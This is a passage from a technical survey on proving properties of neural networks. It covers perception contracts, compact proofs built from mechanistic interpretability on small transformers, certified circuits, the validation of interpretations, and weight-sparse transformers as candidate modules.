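for the whole system, at 99.8% confidence. Testing perception in all conditions for the same eight hours gave 91.55%. The combined method had already reached 93.27% after 15 minutes.

The 94.59% figure depends on more assumptions than the 91.55% figure. It no longer follows if the manufacturer's claim about the radar is wrong. That error would not affect the 91.55%, because the tests included the radar's actual behaviour in the simulator. ScenicProver prints the full argument for the result, including every proof, test and assumption, so readers can see these dependencies.

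Both figures are probabilities for a whole simulated run, so they avoid the problem of dependent frames. But the sensors in the case study are simple formulas that add errors to the true distance, not neural networks. Vin and colleagues also leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work.

### Which assumptions researchers state

Few papers state their assumptions so fully. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* examined 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance from 2014 to 2024, and extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. The researchers labelled each assumption with one or more subjects. Of these labels, 53.8% concerned the mathematical model of the system and only 8.5% concerned sensing or perception. Safety was the most common kind of guarantee, but many safety guarantees held only for particular starting states. Explicit assumptions about neural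 networks were rare, even though these systems often use them.

The selection of papers may explain part of this result. The survey notes that its search probably favoured papers on modelling and verification over those on perception, and that page limits may have led authors to omit assumptions.

The survey recommends that researchers report two probabilities separately:

Pr(data) [ Pr(run) [the guarantee holds] ≥ 1 − α ] ≥ 1 − δ.

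The inner probability concerns what happens in a run, and the outer one concerns whether the collected data were representative enough to support the claim. ScenicProver's result has this form, with 1 − α = 94.59% and 1 − δ = 99.8%. If a report gives only "99%", readers can't tell which probability that is.

Contracts should also state what a component does when its assumptions fail. Zheng and colleagues recommend that it report "unknown" or a degraded status instead of passing on a doubtful estimate. They point out that a written contract for a learned component documents assumptions and expected properties but is not by itself a guarantee.

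A safety proof can be useful even if it depends on an unproved claim about perception. Under the survey's definitions, a guarantee about a model also holds for the real system if the assumption linking the two is true. The proof therefore reduces the broad question of whether the car is safe to a narrower one that engineers can investigate, such as whether the distance error stays below 0.25 metres in daylight. It also shows which errors are harmless, so engineers can concentrate their tests on the others.

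This defence is strongest when engineers can measure whether the assumption holds, as they can with a distance estimate. The assumption that future images will resemble the test images is harder to check, because no test before deployment can confirm it, although new data can refute it.

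## Proofs built from a reverse-engineered network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a trained network's weights and hidden values to work out what algorithm the network computes. If they succeed, they can give a meaning to hidden values that had none before training, and a proof can use that meaning. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tests whether such explanations make proofs shorter.

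For a network with finitely many possible inputs, the simplest proof of its accuracy is to run it on every input and count the right answers. This gives the exact accuracy, but the computation required grows with the number of inputs. A compact proof uses an explanation of how the network computes its answer, so there are far fewer cases to check.

The first part of each proof is a mathematical argument that a certain calculation on the weights gives a lower bound on the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The second part runs that calculation on one particular network. A mistaken explanation of how the network works can therefore weaken the bound but can't make it false, just as CoVeNN's wrong guesses can't make its proofs wrong.

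### A network that finds the largest number

Gross and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to output the largest of K whole numbers between 0 and 63. In the main experiment K is 4, so there are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. Each network has no ReLU layers and one attention head, which scores every input number and converts the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The network then computes a score for each of the 64 possible answers and outputs the highest-scoring one.

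This computation divides into three parts:

- the attention part (the "QK circuit") sets the weights a₁, …, a₄ of the input numbers t₁, …, t₄;
- the copying part (the "OV circuit") turns each input number t into a list C(t) of 64 answer scores;
- the direct path bypasses the attention head and adds a list D(t₄) that depends only on the last number.

Apart from small effects of the numbers' order, the result is

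answer scores = a₁C(t₁) + a₂C(t₂) + a₃C(t₃) + a₄C(t₄) + D(t₄).

Gross and colleagues found that the network puts most of the weight on the largest number and copies it. Raising an input number by one multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so for the input 10, 50, 20, 49, the number 50 gets about 77% of the weight and 49 gets nearly all the rest. For every number above about 6, the copying part gives that same number the highest score. The direct path has little effect.

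The weight a on the largest number can serve as an interface condition between attention and copying. Suppose that copying the largest number puts the right answer ahead of every wrong one by at least m. Suppose also that copying any other number favours a wrong answer by at most r, and that the direct path does so by at most s. The network's answer is then right whenever

a · m > (1 − a) · r + s.

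In the network that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, m is usually at least 7 and r is typically about 43. If we ignore s, a must exceed about 86% for the proof to succeed. When the other three numbers are all at least 3 below the largest, a is at least 93%, so the proof succeeds. When one of them is only 1 below, a is at most about 77%, so the proof fails even though the network nearly always answers correctly.

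### Three proofs

The table gives averages over 151 networks trained from different random seeds.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% (exact) |
| Using the division into parts | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Using further structure in the weights | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |

The second proof uses the fact that the attention head computes a weighted average. The network is right on an input if it is right on all the simpler inputs with the same largest number, the same last number and at most one other value from the original. For 7, 50, 31, 12, these include 7, 50, 7, 12 and 31, 50, 31, 12. The proof therefore goes through combinations of three numbers, however long the input is. It loses about five percentage points because it assumes the worst order of the numbers and counts an input as wrong if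 any of its simpler versions might fail.

The third proof avoids checking every combination of three numbers. An input number's attention score depends almost entirely on its size and hardly at all on the last number, so the proof can treat all numbers well below the largest as a single worst case. It also bounds several parts of the computation separately, which can lose cancellations between them, as a box does. Gross and colleagues reduce this loss by first moving the average of one part into the other. Without this step, the third proof guarantees only 34.9%.

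### Understanding, length and tightness

The full study compared 102 proof strategies, consisting of the first two proofs and 100 variants of the third. Gross and colleagues also trained 604 more networks, with K equal to 5, 10 or 20. For K = 20, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, or 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3 took. The second proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 94.1% for K = 5, 91.4% for K = 10 and 88.4% for K = 20.

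How much understanding a proof uses is measured by counting the free parameters that its explanation leaves open. Brute force leaves about 2³⁰, the second proof 2¹⁴, and the variants of the third 2¹² or 2¹³. The shorter proofs leave fewer open. This link is partly built into the measure, because a proof has to check case by case whatever it leaves unexplained.

Shorter proofs also gave weaker bounds, since every simplification discards some detail. But among proofs of the same kind, the bound was tighter when the explanation fitted the network better. Some variants replace the table of attention scores with a rank-one approximation, in which each entry is the product of one number for its row and one for its column. In the clearest case, a measure of how well this approximation fits accounted for 41% of the variation in the bound across networks.

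The proofs identify whole classes of inputs on which the network cannot fail. Testing the network on random inputs is enough to estimate its average accuracy, but it doesn't show which untested inputs are safe. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, also see compact proofs as a way to judge competing explanations of a network.

### Errors without structure

Each part of a trained network differs from its idealised description by some error. If the error has a pattern, researchers can add that pattern to the description. The remaining error looks like noise, and Gross and colleagues identify the accumulation of these structureless errors as a key obstacle to compact proofs.

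Suppose the idealised network puts the right answer ahead by 3, and the real network adds 100 remainders, each either 0.1 or −0.1. In the worst case they add up to −10, so the proof fails. If their signs were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the total would typically be about 1 in size and would reach −3 only about 0.2% of the time. But a proof can't assume independence. Adding up the actual remainders for every input would avoid that assumption, but it would take as much work as running the network on every input.

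Multiplication makes the problem worse. The table of attention scores is the product of four matrices. Gross and colleagues removed the main patterns from each matrix and tried to bound the product of the four remainders. They needed to know how far two entries in the same row could differ. For the network they studied most closely, the results were:

| Method | Largest difference within a row |
|---|---|
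| Actual value | 1.85 |
| Multiply the remainders, then bound the product by its spectral norm | 10.7 |
| Multiply the four spectral norms | 43 |
| Method whose cost grows in line with the number of weights | 97 |
| Multiply the four Frobenius norms (a cheaper measure of size) | 2,732 |

In the same units, raising an input number by one raises its attention score by about 7, so the actual remainder is harmless in most cases. But with a bound of 43, the proof must allow for the possibility that a number 6 below the largest gets as much weight as the largest.

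A better method, which multiplies out some of the matrices, lowered the bound to 5.7. When Gross and colleagues replaced it with the method that gave 97, the accuracy they could prove for this network fell from 64% to 29%. They speculate that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in real networks, in which case better interpretability research would not remove the obstacle.

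### Modular addition

The Max-of-K networks have no ReLU layers, which are harder to explain. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a ReLU layer of 512 neurons in a transformer that adds two numbers modulo 59. Earlier researchers had described this layer's inputs and outputs but had checked the connection between them only by trying every input.

Yip and colleagues found that the layer approximates an integral. For inputs a and b and a possible answer c, the integral is

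∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs from −π to π and k is one of a few frequencies that the network uses. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer. Each neuron has its own angle φ and contributes one rectangle to the area under the curve. The angles are spread roughly evenly, so the sum of the rectangles is close to the integral.

The curve's slope is never more than 2, which limits how far it can rise or fall across each rectangle. This gives an error bound that holds for every a, b and c at once, and the computation it requires grows only linearly with the number of neurons. For the network's four frequencies, the bound was between 48% and 70% of the integral's average size, while the actual error was only 3% to 5%. The bound is so much larger because it adds up the errors of all the rectangles, whereas the areas above and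 below the curve largely cancel.

Yip and colleagues then trained 150 more networks and found that 100 of the 151 fitted the main pattern closely enough to compute bounds. Where the actual errors were small, the median bound using the explanation was 40%, compared with 85% for a naive bound. These figures concern the error of one layer and don't guarantee that the network's answers are right.

### Combining permutations

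Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, did prove bounds on accuracy. Their networks take two permutations of five objects and output the result of applying one after the other. There are 120 such permutations, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. The proof works as follows:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised version of the network.
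2. Compute the margin by which the idealised network prefers the right answer.
3. Bound how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count an input as correct if the margin is larger than this difference.

The idealised network treats all inputs symmetrically, so its margin is the same for every input and step 2 needs only one run. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for brute force.

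Across 100 trained networks, the average bound was 50.4%, although the actual accuracy was 100%. The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks and close to nothing for about half. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues examined the failures and found that many of these networks did not match the explanation. Some, for example, lacked neurons that it requires. Without the networks that visibly did not match, the average bound was 91.7%.

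They also built a proof from an earlier explanation of the same task. It guaranteed 0% for every network, even though that explanation did identify real features of the weights. They treat a tight bound as strong evidence for an explanation, but they don't treat a poor bound as strong evidence against one, because the proof may be too pessimistic.

### Towards language models

In all these studies, people wrote a new proof for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to automate this step using a crosscoder, a second network trained to describe the hidden values at many layers with one shared list of features. The proof compares the real hidden values with the crosscoder's description of them. If layer l can magnify an existing error by at most a factor Kₗ, then

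error after layer l ≤ Kₗ · (error before layer l) + new error in layer l.

If each layer doubles the error bound and adds a new error of 1, the bound is 15 after four layers and 1,023 after ten.

The researchers worked with TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories. They obtained meaningful bounds within single ReLU-type layers, but none for the whole model. Much of the error arises when several features affect the same neuron, so they trained crosscoders in which a single feature dominates each neuron. They measured, but did not prove, that keeping only each neuron's dominant feature in one layer retained 63% of the performance recovered by the full description, compared with 10% for ordinary crosscoders.

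In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) aim for narrower guarantees. They certify that facts about a transformer's attention, such as which inputs get the most weight, hold for all small changes to one input.

### Estimates instead of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggest that future work could replace worst-case bounds with typical-case estimates. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their study, is developing this approach. In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, ARC describes its research as an attempt to combine interpretability with formal verification, using explanations written in mathematics.

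The basic idea is to treat unexplained quantities as independent until somebody finds a reason not to. In the example with 100 remainders, the estimate for their total would be 0, with a typical deviation of 1. If a researcher then showed that 40 of them always share the same sign, the typical deviation would rise to about 4, and the estimated risk of a wrong answer would also rise.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) tests this approach on networks with random weights. Its algorithm estimates a network's average output over random inputs without running the network on any of them. At each layer, it passes on a summary of how the hidden values are distributed, such as their averages and how pairs of neurons vary together. This summary takes the place of an interface condition, but it describes how values typically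 behave without bounding them.

On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the algorithm outperformed random sampling with the same amount of computation, in some cases by a factor of over 100. Its advantage was greatest for rare events. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues also proved that for a fixed number of layers, n neurons per layer and a small enough target error ε, the computation it needs grows in proportion to n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling. The proof covers networks whose neurons apply a polynomial instead of ReLU.

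This theorem bounds the average squared error over all random choices of weights, so the estimate for any one network could still be far off. Trained networks are also not random, because training creates relations between neurons. If an explanation misses one of these relations, the estimate may be wrong in the same way as the perception models that ignored persistent glare. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues note that such estimates also need a formal description of the inputs, which is available for board games or simulated environments but not for photographs of roads.

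An estimate also can't serve as a premise in the sequential rule. If the first part of a network satisfies an interface condition on nearly all inputs, the second part's guarantee doesn't cover the other inputs. That may be acceptable when the aim is to estimate average accuracy. It is a bigger problem when an attacker can choose the inputs, because they would look for the rare ones on which the remainders all shift the output in the same direction.

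## Circuits as candidate module boundaries

Compact proofs explain a whole network at once, but so far they work only for small networks. Researchers more often look for a circuit, the subset of a trained network's components that carries out one behaviour, such as closing a quotation mark in computer code. If a circuit could serve as a module, engineers could draw module boundaries around a named behaviour instead of between layers whose values have no clear labels.

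To serve as a module, a circuit would have to meet three conditions:

- it agrees with the full network over a whole region of inputs;
- its output stays predictable when values in the rest of the network vary;
- a short statement describes the values that cross its edge.

### What ordinary circuit discovery shows

Researchers usually find a circuit by starting with the full network and removing components. They remove a component by patching it, which means replacing its value with a constant, such as zero or its average over a dataset. If the output on some sample inputs barely changes, they leave the component out of the circuit.

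In *Weight Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) tested circuits from one such method on small language models. In one task, the model completes sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her", and the pronoun should match the first name. The two names in the samples always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% even when both names had the same gender, so it wasn't just choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. But many of the 77 circuits that did well enough on the samples gave the right pronoun almost no probability when both names had the same gender.

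Components can also behave differently once the rest is frozen. In another of Drori's circuits, an attention head gave equal weight to every word, although in the full model it focused on the name. The method also found a circuit for a nonsense task, outputting "is" after male names and "when" after female ones. That circuit had about 30 components, compared with about 10 for the ordinary pronoun task. A commenter on Drori's post suggests that with enough components to choose from, a search can freeze ones whose effects cancel in exactly the way the task requires. The commenter recommends testing circuits against adversarially chosen replacements.

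These tests don't address the third condition, because they list components without describing what those components need from the rest of the network.

### Certifying a circuit with a verifier

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the sample tests with proofs. Let f(x) be the full network's output, and let f_C(x | a) be the output when the components outside the circuit C have the values a. The paper defines two kinds of robustness for a region Z and a tolerance δ:

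- Input robustness: for one fixed a, such as all zeros, |f_C(z | a) − f(z)| ≤ δ for every input z in Z.
- Patching robustness: for each sample input x, |f_C(x | a) − f(x)| ≤ δ for every a that the rest of the network produces on some input in Z.

For example, suppose a network adds u₁ = max(0, x) and u₂ = max(0, 0.5 − x), and we propose u₁ alone as the circuit, with a tolerance of 0.1. At x = 1, setting u₂ to zero changes nothing, because it is already zero. If x lies between 0.4 and 1, u₂ is at most 0.1, so setting it to zero changes the output by at most 0.1, and the circuit is input-robust on that region. It is also patching-robust at x = 1, since any value of u₂ from 0 to 0.1 keeps the output within the tolerance. If x ranges from 0 to 1, u₂ can reach 0.5, and both guarantees fail.

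To check either property, Hadad and colleagues join the full network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network. For input robustness, both halves receive the same input, and the verifier αβ-CROWN bounds the difference between their outputs. For patching robustness, the circuit receives the sample x while the full network receives a varying input z, and extra connections copy the values outside the circuit from the full network into the circuit's half. A three-branch version lets both inputs vary and certifies both properties at once.

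Patching robustness is an assume-guarantee statement. The assumption is that the rest of the network takes values it could take on some input in Z, and the guarantee is that the output stays within δ of the original. If engineers replaced the rest of the network, the guarantee would still hold as long as the new values stayed among the old ones. But the only description of the old values is the old network, so to check a replacement, engineers would need a simpler condition, such as a box, and would have to prove the guarantee again for every value the box allows.

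### How small a certified circuit is

Hadad and colleagues define four increasingly strict senses in which a circuit can be minimal. They illustrate them with a toy network whose inputs x₁ and x₂ are 0 or 1. Its six components are v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂ and v₆ = 0, where ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network combines all six with ⊕. The output is x₂ because v₂ cancels v₃ and v₄ cancels v₅.

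| Notion | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular component breaks the circuit | All six |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

The main algorithm goes through the components once, from the output backwards, and removes each one that the verifier proves can be removed harmlessly. Repeating the passes until no more can be removed gives a locally minimal circuit. With n components, this can take on the order of n² checks, compared with n for a single pass. A binary search needs about log n checks but guarantees only a quasi-minimal circuit.

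A single pass reaches a subset-minimal circuit if adding components never breaks a working circuit, a property called monotonicity. The toy network lacks this property because v₁ works alone but fails when v₂ is added. Hadad and colleagues proved that monotonicity holds for the combined guarantee if two conditions are met: the patching region contains the input region, and any values that parts of the network take on different inputs can also occur together on one input. Trained networks generally fail the second condition. Each layer's values determine the next layer's, so first-layer values from one image usually can't occur with second-layer values from another. The theorem therefore doesn't establish subset-minimality for ordinary networks, but the robustness proofs don't depend on the theorem.

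The slowest algorithm searches for blocking sets, which are groups of components whose joint removal breaks the network. Under monotonicity, every working circuit contains at least one member of each blocking set, so the size of the smallest collection of components that includes a member of each is a lower bound on circuit size. On a small digit classifier, some circuits from the single pass matched this bound.

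The next table shows the input robustness results. Each circuit covers small changes to three images. "Standard" means the same single-pass algorithm with sample tests instead of proofs.

| Network | Components | Standard size | Standard circuits that are robust | Certified size | Time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 19% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 72 filters | 16.5 | 47% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
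| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 28% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Taxiing aircraft | 8 filters | 5.8 | 10% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

(The paper also gives 31 neurons for the digit network, but the network's layers add up to 34.) The certified circuits are all robust by construction and only slightly larger than the standard ones, which took less than a second to find. Between 33% and 63% of the standard circuits passed the test for patching robustness. The certified circuits were again similar in size, and smaller for digits. On CIFAR-10, however, they kept 66 of the 72 filters.

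The networks and regions are both small, and the digit classifier has only 10,479 parameters, which is tiny by current standards. When the limit on pixel changes in the digit images rose from 0.01 to 0.05, the certified circuits grew from 16 neurons to 29. Some of those neurons may remain only because a query timed out, since the algorithm removes a component only after a completed proof.

A certified circuit could replace the network in later proofs. If, throughout the region, each of the circuit's scores lies within δ of the network's and its highest score exceeds the others by more than 2δ, the network must give the same answer. But the main experiments with classifiers bound only the score of the correct class, which isn't enough for this argument. When Hadad and colleagues required all ten digit scores to stay within 4 of the originals, the certified circuits kept 28 of the 34 neurons.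 Certifying a circuit also requires analysing the full network together with a copy of the circuit, so a certified circuit can save work only if engineers reuse it for many later queries about the same region.

### Do explanations of parts combine?

A small circuit can still be hard to explain. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, test explanations written as short programs. Each step of the program corresponds to one part of the network. An abstraction function translates the network's hidden values into the program's symbols, and a concretization function translates symbols back into hidden values. The paper then requires four kinds of agreement, which it calls axioms:

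| | One step at a time | All steps up to a point |
|---|---|---|
| The program's symbols match the network's translated values | Component equivalence | Prefix equivalence |
| Substituting the program leaves the network's answer unchanged | Component replaceability | Prefix replaceability |

The prefix tests in the right-hand column are the compositional ones. They give each step whatever the earlier steps of the program produced, whereas the single-step tests in the left-hand column give each step correct input from the real network. If each of 20 steps is wrong on 5% of inputs, the union bound allows the whole chain to be wrong on every input. Palumbo and colleagues point out that a well-known earlier explanation of a network for modular addition was supported only by evidence of the single-step kind.

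Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a two-layer transformer that solves 2-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a list of two-part conditions, such as "x₀ or not x₁". The lists had ten conditions and up to five variables, and the network was right 99.76% of the time. They concluded that its first layer parses the text into conditions. In the second layer, 34 neurons test different sets of the 32 possible assignments, and the network answers "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is strongly active.

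In the simple description of the 34 neurons, a neuron becomes active if any assignment on its list works. The detailed description uses a decision tree for each neuron, because some assignments make a neuron less active. The table gives 95% confidence upper limits on the prefix error rates.

| Steps covered | Symbols differ | Network's answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | 0.004% | 4.2% |
| Parsing and testing, simple version | 30.9% | 0.3% |
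| Parsing and testing, detailed version | 18.2% | 1.3% |

The simple version preserved the answer better but described the neurons worse, so a test of final answers alone would favour the less accurate description. In the first row, the parsed conditions matched on every test input, yet rebuilding the hidden values from them changed 4.2% of the answers. The second layer is therefore sensitive to something besides the conditions, much as a leaky concept layer passes on information beyond its concepts.

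The results also depend on the translations. Palumbo and colleagues got the low error rates in the last column only by giving active neurons a value of 2, well above their threshold of 0.5 for counting a neuron as active. Without this adjustment, 13.5% of answers changed for the simple version and 24.9% for the detailed one. In the modular addition network, the symbols matched perfectly when values with the same later effects counted as equal, but the second step failed completely when the comparison used values rounded to one decimal place.

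The symbols are close to the short description that a module boundary needs, such as "the list of conditions in the formula". But the error rates are estimates for random formulas, so they support a probabilistic contract for such formulas, not a proof for every formula.

### Whether trained networks contain separable parts

Early evidence on separability was mixed. In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) trained networks to find the odd one out among four images when the rule combined two subroutines. In one task, one shape had to be inside another and touching it. They then searched each network for a subnetwork that could judge "inside" but not "touching". If the two subroutines are separate, deleting that subnetwork should damage judgements about "inside" more than judgements about "touching".

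Many networks showed this pattern, including some language models trained on grammar tasks. In one image network, however, the subroutine for contact occupied a small separate subnetwork, while the one for number was spread out. Three of the reported patterns did not differ from those in networks with random weights. Pretraining made the separation more consistent for language but not for images. These tests compare accuracies, so even the positive results show only partial specialisation and do not show how the two parts affect each other.

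One reason for the overlap is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so features share neurons and the connections between layers. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* studies a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. Writing out a separate weight for every pair of features, words or positions that can affect each other gives about 331 million weights. Some of these only do harm. For example, the strongest direct connection from the word fragment "IN" favours "utions" as the next fragment, although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data.

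Removing the 70% of these weights with the least effect barely worsened the model's predictions. This is encouraging for producing a readable description, but the result is an average over ordinary text, and structureless errors would still be a problem for a proof about a module. Even the helpful weights appear to outnumber the original parameters.

### Training networks to have separable parts

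Developers can instead make separation a goal of training, as activation-driven training does with one module per class. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) describe an approach developed at OpenAI that doesn't fix the modules in advance. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, which leaves each neuron with few connections. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 remains. On 20 simple Python tasks, the resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall performance.

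The smallest example is a circuit that closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double ones, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string. The main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. An engineer could plausibly write a condition for a boundary with so few connections. A circuit that tracks how deeply lists are nested has many more, with 283 on its six main channels and 1,217 on further parts.

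Understanding the nesting circuit let Gao and colleagues predict when it fails. The circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text, so a long list dilutes the signal. As predicted, the full model closed long nested lists incorrectly, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. A contract for this circuit would therefore need an assumption about the length of the text.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) looked for short descriptions of when single weights matter in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. In two sparse models, 15% and 9.6% of the sampled nonzero weights had a description that held up reliably on new text, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. They also note that one weight can belong to many circuits. Circuits that share weights can't be replaced independently, because retraining one changes the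 others.

Gao and colleagues estimate that their weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and to run as ordinary models of the same ability. They don't expect such models ever to match the most capable ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that keeping weight-sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights is still difficult. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) restricts how many neurons can be active at once instead of how many weights are nonzero. Most neurons then respond to a single recognisable feature, and moderately wider layers can make up for the lost performance.

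### The cases for and against

The argument for using circuits as modules is that their boundaries could have a meaning, which the boundaries of hidden layers lack. The quotation-mark circuit has few connections and a function that can be described. Hadad and colleagues show with proofs that certifying a circuit need not make it much larger, and they expect their method to work on larger networks as verifiers improve.

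However, the examples that meet one condition usually miss another. Hadad and colleagues proved agreement over regions but didn't describe what crosses a circuit's edge. Gao and colleagues described circuits but tested them by patching with averages, which they acknowledge is an imperfect test. Drori reproduced the finding that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, but the misleading circuits described earlier also came from sparse models. Drori blames the search method rather than sparse training, so an obvious next experiment is to run a certified search on a sparse model. A sparse transformer with thousands of neurons per layer would still be much harder to verify than a digit classifier with 34.

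A circuit also covers only the behaviour that researchers looked for. A proof about closing strings does not cover the rest of a program, and a requirement such as "never deceive the user" may not correspond to any single circuit. Gao and colleagues propose training a sparse model alongside an existing large model on a narrow set of tasks, such as those involving deception, with learned translations between the two models' hidden values. In early tests, changing one value in the sparse model shifted the existing model's output in the expected direction. To extend a proof from the sparse model to the existing one, engineers would also need to bound how far the two can differ, and certifying that bound would mean verifying the existing model as well.
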